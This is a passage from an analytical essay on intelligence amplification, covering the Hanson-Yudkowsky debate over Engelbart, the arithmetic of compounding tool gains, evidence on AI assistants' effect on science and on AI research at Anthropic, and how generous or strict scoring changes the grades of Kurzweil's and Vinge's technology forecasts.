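In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how fast AI might improve itself, and Engelbart became one of their test cases. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

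In "Engelbart as UberTool?", Hanson wrote that Engelbart had come closer to this plan than anyone else he knew of, though Engelbart never talked of taking over the world. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson wrote that the tools had not made the team "radically productive, even at the task of improving their tools".

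Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software in advance. Engelbart's system was also hard to learn, which probably made it harder to attract such a community. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay's remark that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that most people don't want to learn the violin.

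Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the tools had improved the wrong part of the work. He wrote that if Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a word processor he expected to make writers 20 per cent more productive would make them only 2 per cent more productive. It makes cutting and pasting easier, but the writer still has to think of good sentences and arguments, which depends on brain processes that nobody can inspect or edit. Yudkowsky doubted that any software yet written could turn an average user into an Engelbart. He thought this would probably require rewiring the brain directly, which, if true, means that external tools cannot make people superhuman.

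Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. It's a fair challenge, since nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50 per cent gain would matter little unless it led to further gains. He drew a comparison with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. The compiler may become 50 per cent faster when run on its own code, but only once, because the faster version is no better at finding improvements.

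Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small team relies mostly on advances made by others. If it produces only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, making its own work 50 per cent more productive adds half a per cent to its overall progress. This argument, which is close to Hanson's point about communities, explains well why a single laboratory would gain little. It doesn't apply to search engines and smartphones, because nearly every engineer and scientist in the world acquired them. If their gains failed to compound, the more likely reason is that users still had to do the hardest thinking themselves. AI assistants do produce sentences and arguments, so Yudkowsky's objection to the word processor applies much less to them.

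### When gains compound

Simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that a new tool raises toolmakers' output by an amount *g*, and that each gain helps them make tools that bring a further gain *k* times as large. The total gain is:

*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + *gk*³ + …

If *k* is less than 1, the gains shrink and the total never exceeds *g* ÷ (1 − *k*). If *k* is greater than 1, each gain is larger than the one before and the total has no limit. Starting from a gain of 20 per cent of the original output:

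| *k* | First three gains | Total after ten rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20%, 2%, 0.2% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20%, 10%, 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20%, 18%, 16.2% | 130% | 200% |
| 1.1 | 20%, 22%, 24.2% | 319% | No limit |

In Yudkowsky's example, a word processor has a *k* of about 0.1. If *k* were 0.9, output would eventually triple, which everyone would notice, but progress would still level off. A large improvement in people's work is therefore poor evidence of runaway progress.

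In practice, *k* falls as people use up the easy improvements, and it may rise when a tool takes over a kind of work that earlier tools didn't do. Growth also depends on how long each round takes. If every round took twice as long as the last, growth would keep slowing even with a *k* of 1.1, whereas Vinge expected it to speed up.

### Productivity in the years of search and smartphones

If search engines and smartphones had set off compounding gains, economic growth should have accelerated as they spread. The economist Chad Syverson (2017) found that American labour productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work, grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by about 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015. Over ten years, the first rate raises output per hour by 32 per cent and the second by 14 per cent. The Web and office computers spread during the faster period,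 so they may have contributed to it. But growth slowed in the United States and dozens of other countries just as smartphones arrived and search became routine.

Research became less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divided the rate of improvement in various fields by the number of researchers working on them, after adjusting for pay. Doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising.

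Search engines may still have helped researchers, since the decline might have been steeper without them. But a single improvement can't offset a continuing decline for long. If search had doubled what every researcher accomplished, which is about as much as Licklider might have gained from it, it would have offset only about 13 years of decline.

Defenders of the technology reply that the statistics miss most of what it provides. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods mainly at the prices people pay, and people pay nothing for web search or online maps. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much money they would want to give up such services. The median answer for going without all search engines for a year was $17,530. Multiplied by roughly 250 million adults, that would come to more than $4 trillion a year.

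Syverson estimated that the slowdown cost the United States about $2.7 trillion of output a year by 2015. Even if free services were worth that much, only the growth in their value since 2004 could explain why productivity slowed afterwards, because Americans already had search engines then. GDP has also never counted the difference between what people pay for a thing and what it is worth to them. That difference was large for antibiotics and refrigerators too, so adding it for search alone overstates recent progress relative to earlier periods. If mismeasurement were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger in countries where people spent more on information technology, but Syverson found that it was not.

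For particular fields, Bloom and his co-authors counted components on chips and bushels of crops per acre. Those counts don't depend on the price of a search, so the reply about free goods doesn't affect these results. People may well have gained more from their phones than the national accounts record, but there is no sign that those gains made invention accelerate.

### What AI assistants have done for scientists

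The most recent broad survey on AI assistants is in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The 637 scientists surveyed said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 can do about 1.2 times as much in the same week, which is a useful gain but far smaller than a runaway would seem to need.

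The seven-hour figure may also be too high. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 per cent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The scientists also estimated the hours themselves, and METR's trial with programmers showed that such estimates can be badly wrong.

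About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. If a biologist has three times as many ideas but the same number of laboratory benches, most of the extra ideas will wait untested. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions.

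Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans (2026) found a similar narrowing in 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively, apparently because it drew them towards fields that already had plenty of data. Much of the AI in these papers was specialised machine learning that predates AI assistants. The comparison also can't show that AI caused the extra papers, because ambitious scientists with large teams may be quicker to adopt it.

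A randomised trial avoids this problem. In March 2026 researchers at Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them two months' access to Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that those with access started 14 per cent more projects that used data, but did not submit or post more papers. Scientists who had chosen to use coding agents themselves did produce more research than those who had not, which is the sort of comparison Hao and his co-authors had to rely on.

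The trial probably understates what a coding agent can do. It followed people for only six months, and social scientists often take years to finish a paper. In the control group, 35 per cent used some form of AI for analysis anyway, compared with 42 per cent of those who received Claude Code. Even so, the trial fits the survey's picture of people starting more work than they finish.

One widely cited result should be left out. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper reporting that AI had greatly increased the number of new materials industrial scientists discovered. According to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), MIT later said it had no confidence in the data or the research.

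### AI research inside Anthropic

The best place to look for compounding gains is AI research, because researchers there use AI to build better AI. It is the nearest thing to Engelbart's plan since his own laboratory, with thousands of times the money. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes access to extensive internal data. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

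*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, and the result varies with the method of analysis.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Team's overall judgement of progress | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
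| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Same index, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Staff members' estimates of their own work | About 12 times |

The figure that includes other companies' models comes from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

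METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, the team tentatively put AI's share at 80 per cent. Anthropic staff disagreed about the share.

A twelvefold gain at the desk and a doubling of progress can both be roughly right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how with a simple model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that models improve through more computing power and through better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computers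 for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers is fixed, output grows only with the square root of labour:

labour needed = (speed-up in methods)², which gives 2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten. She stresses that it is very uncertain. She uses a square root because she assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and a different balance would change the estimate a good deal.

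Cotra's arithmetic implies that even if AI let every researcher at Anthropic work ten times as fast, the company would progress only twice as fast. The rest of the gain would be lost to waiting for experiments and searching for ideas that have become harder to find. This counts against the hope that assisted researchers will cause runaway progress.

However, better models may help the next group of researchers more than the last, and Cotra thinks the effect could compound very quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. Forecasters had expected less, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

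The evidence doesn't yet show whether *k* is above 1. A company that doubles its pace and then holds steady has made a large gain, as Yudkowsky's compiler did, but a runaway would require the pace to keep rising. METR measured about a year of faster progress after a relatively slow stretch, which may make the change look bigger than it was. The finding also concerns tasks with clear answers, which don't include choosing which experiment to try next.

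### Assisted people and AI working alone

Faster discovery is evidence for intelligence amplification only if people still help to make it faster. METR mainly describes people doing research with AI's help. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. People still chose the ideas, and AI removed the labour that had held them back, much as Licklider had hoped. But staff also described early signs of AI working more independently on some parts of model training.

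Scientists elsewhere seem to keep similar control over their work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. When looking for a direction, they often asked it what to investigate. They followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task demanded expertise. The follow-ups show that the scientists were paying attention, but not whether this improved the results.

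The largest projected gains come from replacing researchers with AI in all but physical work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how far AI might speed up different fields. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and would rise by as much as 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical. The researchers presented these as scenarios, not forecasts. The doubling could count as intelligence amplification, since researchers would still do much of the work. The larger gain would be an achievement of artificial intelligence instead, because AI would do all of the thinking.

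That study also found that researchers used Claude mostly to analyse data and write. They used it little to generate ideas or collect data, which they rated in a survey as the most important tasks. So far, AI has mostly helped with the parts of research that scientists value less. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are exceptions, because AI has produced central ideas there. Programs can also check proofs in these fields, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first for this reason, while others wait for laboratory work and clinical trials. Discovery may therefore accelerate most in the fields where people using AI contribute least to it.

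METR compared one period with another, not assisted researchers with AI working alone, so nobody knows how much of Anthropic's acceleration depends on researchers choosing the experiments. That share may soon shrink. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such projections are risky, but if Todd is even roughly right, the "fairly long interim" in which Licklider expected people and computers to make the main advances together will have lasted only a few years in AI research.

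## Generous and strict scoring of vague technology forecasts

People who agree on the facts about phones, search engines and AI assistants can still disagree about whether Vinge was right, because they score his forecasts differently. Generous scorers count a forecast as true if something broadly like it happened, while strict scorers require every part to have happened, to the degree and by the date the forecaster stated. Kurzweil's record shows how much this choice matters, since people who graded his forecasts found anywhere from 7 to 94 per cent of them right.

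### Kurzweil's grades

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent.

Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had given the same book an even higher grade. The science journalist John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil had then counted only 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a total of 94 per cent.

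The researcher Stuart Armstrong was dissatisfied with the ratings of Kurzweil's forecasts he found online, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded them more harshly. In 2020, another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. The programmer Dan Luu (2022), working alone, graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

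| Grader | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108, about 2009 | 94% | 3%, with 3% partly right |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, about 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly right |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, about 2009 | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |
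| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105, about 2019 | About 24% true or weakly true | About two-thirds false or weakly false |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, for various dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The graders worked from different lists of predictions. The four sets of grades for 2009 cover one book and one year, so they differ mainly because of the graders and how they divided up the text. The predictions for 2019 were made twice as far in advance. Luu's list drew on several books and, as he noted, omitted quite a few of Kurzweil's predictions, so his 7 per cent doesn't directly contradict Kurzweil's 86 per cent. He chose the list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in an article that repeated the 86 per cent figure.

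Even the volunteers' grades are hard to judge without a comparison. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review by Fye and co-workers of technology forecasts that named a year. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range ones did. By that comparison, 42 per cent after ten years and 24 per cent after twenty are respectable. But the same paper cites a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, in which about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were right, so forecasts about computers may have been easier.

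### Dividing up sentences

Kurzweil's count of his own predictions rose from 108 to 147 within a year, although the book had not changed. Graders have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins, and that choice affects the score.

In one sentence, Kurzweil predicted that people would mainly use portable computers, and that these would be much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of ten years earlier. He later graded the sentence as two correct predictions. Luu, by contrast, was strict about keeping clauses together. One item on his list had people using computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the book-sized computers but marked the item wrong because the prediction joined the sizes with "and". Kurzweil had graded the original sentence as essentially correct, citing electronic book readers, small music players and a computer worn on the wrist.

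Suppose that each clause a forecaster writes has an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. Someone who grades clauses separately will give a score of about 80 per cent. Someone who joins them in threes will give:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

If each sentence has five clauses, the score falls to 33 per cent, even though the forecaster's knowledge of the future is the same in each case.

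It is fair to score the clauses of a forecast separately only if each would be worth knowing by itself. Vinge's route to superhuman intelligence through interfaces has two parts: the interfaces become intimate, and their users can reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. Giving him half a point because people keep their phones close would be misleading, since intimacy mattered to his forecast only as a way to superhuman intelligence.

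### What "common" means

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he graded this correct. His evidence included a range of clothing with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets, music players worn on the sleeve, and health monitors woven into underwear. He argued that he had predicted only that such things would be common, not that all computers would take this form.

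He had also predicted that three-dimensional computer chips would be in common use, and in 2010 he insisted that they were. Rennie called them a niche product, citing a market survey's forecast that even in 2015 they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest. Kurzweil and Rennie disagreed mainly about how many of something there must be before it is common. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil used "common" for anything a person could buy, and "typical" for anything a person would not be surprised to see.

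Rennie also showed that a defender who weakens a word too far can turn a forecast into a description of what already exists, and the generous reading of Vinge has the same problem. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small that people would embed them in clothing and their surroundings. If he meant only that phones and other devices would replace desktop computers, he was describing products already on sale. The BlackBerry phone had come out in 2002, and some of his audience probably had one with them.

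### Near misses in date

Kurzweil rated predictions "essentially correct" when he expected them to come true within a few years. For example, he had forecast that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM was due to start running one in 2012. A critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong".

Kurzweil defended himself with a scene from a film he was making. He had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. In the film, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct, since his critics had expected such things to take centuries or never happen.

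This is a good reply to anyone who says a technology will never arrive. But Kurzweil also said he took up forecasting because most inventors fail by getting their timing wrong. Rennie pointed out that anyone who had timed a product launch to Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or widespread live translation could have been in trouble. The date matters to an investor, though not to someone wondering whether machines could ever hold a conversation.

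Graders can treat near misses consistently by dividing the delay by how far ahead the forecaster was looking. The supercomputer was three years late on a forecast about ten years ahead, an error of about 30 per cent. A computer that passed the Turing test in 2033 would be four years late on a forecast thirty years ahead, an error of 13 per cent. Graders can set a limit on this error before they start scoring, instead of arguing about each case.

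*Futurism's Track Record* reports a general impression that futurists have been much better at judging what technology could eventually do than when it would do it. If timing is Kurzweil's main fault, his forecasts for 2019 should look better with time. If he was simply ten years early, most of them should be true in 2029. If he instead expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should come true around 2039, forty years after he published them. Either result would support his judgement of what technology could do, though not his dates.

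### Easy items and linked items

Kurzweil forecast that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true. Kurzweil would therefore score 50 per cent on this pair, although he was wrong about the part that required foresight.

A forecaster can raise his percentage of correct predictions as much as he likes by adding safe ones. Luu thought that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe. One was that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be widely used by 2019. Their use had been growing slowly before Kurzweil wrote and continued to grow slowly afterwards. Luu would not accept boldness as an excuse for a low score if the bold predictions were the ones that failed.

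People find it hard to judge how easy a forecast was to make once they know the outcome. Several of Armstrong's readers suggested comparing Kurzweil with other writers of the time, or asking non-experts in advance which of his new predictions they believed. Either method would be better than deciding afterwards that the correct predictions were obvious.

Forecasts can also depend on one another. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially, and he applied this to laptops, supercomputers and much else. Suppose a list has 20 statements, ten of which follow from one trend, and the forecaster gets half of the other ten right:

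| Counting method | Score if the trend continues | Score if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement separately | 15 of 20 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| The ten linked statements as one | 6 of 11 (55%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

Counting the linked statements separately makes the forecaster look either very good or very bad because of a single judgement. Vinge's forecasts were also linked, since three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended on better hardware. One correct forecast about hardware should therefore not earn him credit three times.

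### Who does the grading

Kurzweil knew much more than most volunteers about what was on sale in 2009. He could point to phone translation programs that had appeared only that year, which some graders had probably never heard of. He also had an obvious interest in scoring well. Armstrong's readers recognised both possibilities, and one proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's reasons and asking them to grade again. If their scores rose sharply, ignorance of the facts would explain much of the gap between his scores and theirs; otherwise, the likelier explanation would be that he had graded himself generously.

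Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 50 per cent for a set of predictions about the software industry. Yegge had scored himself lower and thought people were being too kind. Luu found that the better forecasters he studied tended to be hard on their own mistakes, and he thought this was one reason they were better.

### Six scores from one set of ratings

The volunteers who graded the statements about 2019 gave 3,078 ratings in all, from 1 for true to 5 for false. There are several reasonable ways to turn these ratings into a score.

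| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of all ratings that were "true" or "weakly true" | About 24% |
| Share of all ratings that were "true" | About 12% |
| Statements for which "true" was the most frequent rating | 14 of 105 (13%) |
| Statements with an average rating better than "weakly true" | 8 of 105 (8%) |
| Statements with a median rating of "true" | 6 of 105 (6%) |
| Statements with an average rating nearer "true" than "weakly true" | 3 of 105 (3%) |

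Partial credit accounts for the difference between 24 and 12 per cent. Luu preferred the last method, which gave 3 per cent. He objected, correctly, that adding up ratings across all the statements does not show what share of the statements was true. If every statement had received a few "true" ratings and many "false" ones, 12 per cent of the ratings could be "true" even though no statement was true.

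But averaging has a fault as well. Suppose that eight of ten graders rate a statement as true and two rate it as false. The average is:

(8 × 1 + 2 × 5) ÷ 10 = 1.8

If two graders misread a prediction or don't know the facts, its average can end up closer to "weakly true" than to "true", and it loses its point. For example, more graders rated the prediction about cochlear implants as true than gave it any other rating, but so many rated it as false that its average was about 2.5. The graders probably disagreed about how many implants would count as wide use.

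### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

The dispute over Kurzweil became part of a larger one about whether to take long-range forecasts seriously. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky set out to test that claim in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022).

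He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and had a company called Arb Research search about a third of their non-fiction for predictions. Arb graded hundreds of predictions for accuracy and difficulty, with difficulty ranging from things already generally known to things no existing trend suggested. It also offered to pay anyone who found an error in its grades.

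Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right, and Karnofsky found many of them impressive. Clarke did about as well, but his predictions were easier or vaguer. Heinlein got about 35 per cent right, and some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky concluded that the three together were mediocre but far from hopeless. He rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable successes. He admitted that he had no clear standard for "fine" and that others might judge the same predictions differently.

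Luu disagreed. He accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up, as he said Kurzweil did, and gave several examples:

- Arb had a category for ambiguous predictions and near misses, which Karnofsky left out of his totals. Luu would leave out the ambiguous ones but count a near miss as a miss.
- Some of the items that Arb marked as right were not predictions. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting.
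- Others said only that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could have proved wrong.
- Karnofsky treated "weakly true" ratings of Kurzweil as successes.

Leaving out near misses gives a forecaster a higher score than counting them as wrong. A forecaster with 40 clear hits, 40 clear misses and 20 near misses scores 50 per cent if the near misses are left out and 40 per cent if they count as wrong.

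One of Luu's critics answered that it makes little sense to treat every grade below "true" as false. If a forecaster in 1960 predicts an unlikely development for 2010 and it happens in 2011, that is a very different mistake from predicting it for 1965 when it has still not happened. Scoring both forecasts as zero discards most of what a reader would want to know. The critic also thought Luu relied too much on averages that a few eccentric graders could shift.

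Another reader noticed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain, yet refused to grade predictions that expressed uncertainty. This looks unfair, but the reader accepted on reflection that a forecast containing "may" is less useful for establishing a track record than a confident forecast or one with a stated probability.

Luu and Karnofsky were partly answering different questions. Luu was checking whether statements came true as written, and his rules are better for that because other people can apply them and get roughly the same result. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can see anything useful in the distant future, so near misses are relevant. But he had no standard for judging the forecasts, which makes his verdict of "fine" largely a personal reaction to the record.

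### Whether two informed judges would agree

More precise forecasts would have prevented several of these disputes. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an article for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that he could learn little from old forecasting exercises, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, forecasters in 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. He acknowledged that graders can still score a vague forecast if it is true on every reasonable interpretation or false on every one.

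If two fair-minded judges who knew every relevant fact would still disagree about whether a forecast came true, the wording is at fault and research can't settle the dispute. Otherwise, any dispute between real graders comes from ignorance or bias, and research can help.

The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's 105 statements about 2019 all agreed on only five, which they rated false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality so convincing that people would use it for phone calls, medical examinations or sex. The volunteers disagreed most about a statement that computers would be so widespread that a student without one would rarely have a problem. Informed judges might also disagree about that, since "rarely" could mean one student in ten or one in a thousand.

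The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of expert forecasts, has been especially critical of words like "might". He and his colleagues point out in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. A standard way to score probabilities, called the Brier score, shows how much this matters. For a single event, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the two meanings of "might" give:

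(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

The same word could make a forecast excellent or terrible depending on the word's meaning, so a forecaster who chooses the meaning afterwards can pick the one that scores well.

Tetlock and his colleagues also describe two defences that forecasters use when an event fails to occur: that it almost happened, and that it will happen eventually. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category is an example of the second. The defence may be true, but graders should not accept it unless the forecaster says how late the event can be before the forecast has failed.

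### Vinge's statements scored both ways

Nobody seems to have graded Vinge's 1993 paper as thoroughly as people have graded Kurzweil's predictions. Five of its statements bear on whether today's tools fulfil his forecast, and scoring them both generously and strictly shows why people reach opposite verdicts. The scores are as of December 2026.

| Statement | What kind of statement it is | Generous reading | Strict reading |
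|---|---|---|---|
| People should be able to use computers and networks away from a desk | Proposal for a project | True: phones do this | True: phones do this |
| A person and a chess program could together play better than either alone | Proposal for a project | True: mixed teams won tournaments | True: in 2005 a mixed team won a tournament that programs playing alone had also entered |
| Interfaces may become so intimate that users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent | Possibility, with no date | True: people with phones can answer questions that nobody could answer unaided | False so far: users have more information but not superhuman minds |
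| IA is very likely an easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI | Judgement of difficulty, with no date | True: tools that help people came long before machines that reason well | Not borne out: nobody has become superhuman by this road, and AI has come closer |
| Technology will create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Forecast with dates | True: several heads of AI companies say the Singularity has begun | Open: AI still falls short of people at some work, and four years remain |

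Vinge scores 5 out of 5 under generous scoring. Under strict scoring he scores 2 out of 4, with one statement still undecided. That statement will be settled by 2031, making his strict score either 2 or 3 out of 5.

Another strict grader might give Vinge only 1 out of 4. Mixed chess teams later lost their advantage, and a grader who thinks he meant a lasting one would mark that statement false. In a note he added in 2003, Vinge wrote that, as far as he knew, ordinary chess tournaments still did not admit mixed teams. But he had asked only for "at least some" tournaments to do so, and he never said how long the advantage would last, so giving him the point seems fair.

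The judgement about the easier road is also uncertain. Researchers have never put comparable effort into making people superhuman, so IA might still be easier in principle. A grader could reasonably mark the statement as undecided. The strict total would then be 2 out of 3, with two statements undecided.

The bigger problem is that the statements about desks and chess are not forecasts. Vinge introduced them as "possible projects" that researchers could take on to make progress. He clearly thought they were feasible, and he was right, but proposing a project is not the same as predicting that someone will carry it out. Without the two proposals, the generous total is 3 out of 3 and the strict total is 0 out of 2, with one open, because all of Vinge's strict successes were proposals.

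It also makes sense to give no credit for forecasts that were already true in 1993, but which ones were true depends on how they are read. A generous reading loses three of its successes this way. Portable computers were on sale in 1993, so people could already work away from a desk. On the same reading, the person in Vinge's example with a PhD and a workstation was already as superhuman as a phone user is today. Computers were also already helping people think, while AI was struggling.

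The strict reading excludes none of the forecasts, because none had already come true in 1993. A portable computer then usually needed a telephone socket to reach a network, users were not superhuman, and nobody had reached superhuman intelligence by either route.

| Statements counted | Generous total | Strict total |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4, one open |
| Without the two proposals | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2, one open |
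| Without statements already true in 1993 on the same reading | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4, one open |
| Without proposals or statements already true | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2, one open |

The generous score is perfect in every row, but it rests on fewer and fewer statements, until only the dated forecast is left. That forecast isn't specifically about IA. Vinge would be right if any of his four routes led to greater-than-human intelligence by his deadline, and the executives who say it has arrived are talking about AI. On the generous reading, then, he made one real forecast that came true, but through AI rather than IA, which he thought was the easier route.

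The percentages mean little with so few statements, because choosing five others could give different totals. In the same paper, for example, Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. A generous grader would pass both forecasts, while a strict one would want them to specify the amount and speed of change.

### Whether Vinge's time ran out in 2023

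The abstract of Vinge's 1993 paper says that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", so some readers think the deadline passed in 2023. Readers who rely only on the abstract have called the forecast either remarkably close, because ChatGPT had just appeared, or a failure.

In the same paper, Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The fairest interpretation is that he thought it would more likely than not happen by 2023, and that he would admit to a serious mistake only after 2030. He kept to the same range in 2003 and in his 2010 talk.

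"Surprised" still doesn't specify a probability. An arrival in 2032 would count against him if he meant that he was 90 per cent sure, but it would be a much worse error if he meant 99 per cent. His dates are much clearer than most in this field, but two informed judges could agree on the year of arrival and still disagree about how wrong he had been. They might also disagree about whether a machine that surpasses people in mathematics but not in office work has greater-than-human intelligence, so the forecast may still be in dispute after 2030.

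### *Rainbows End* and the year 2025

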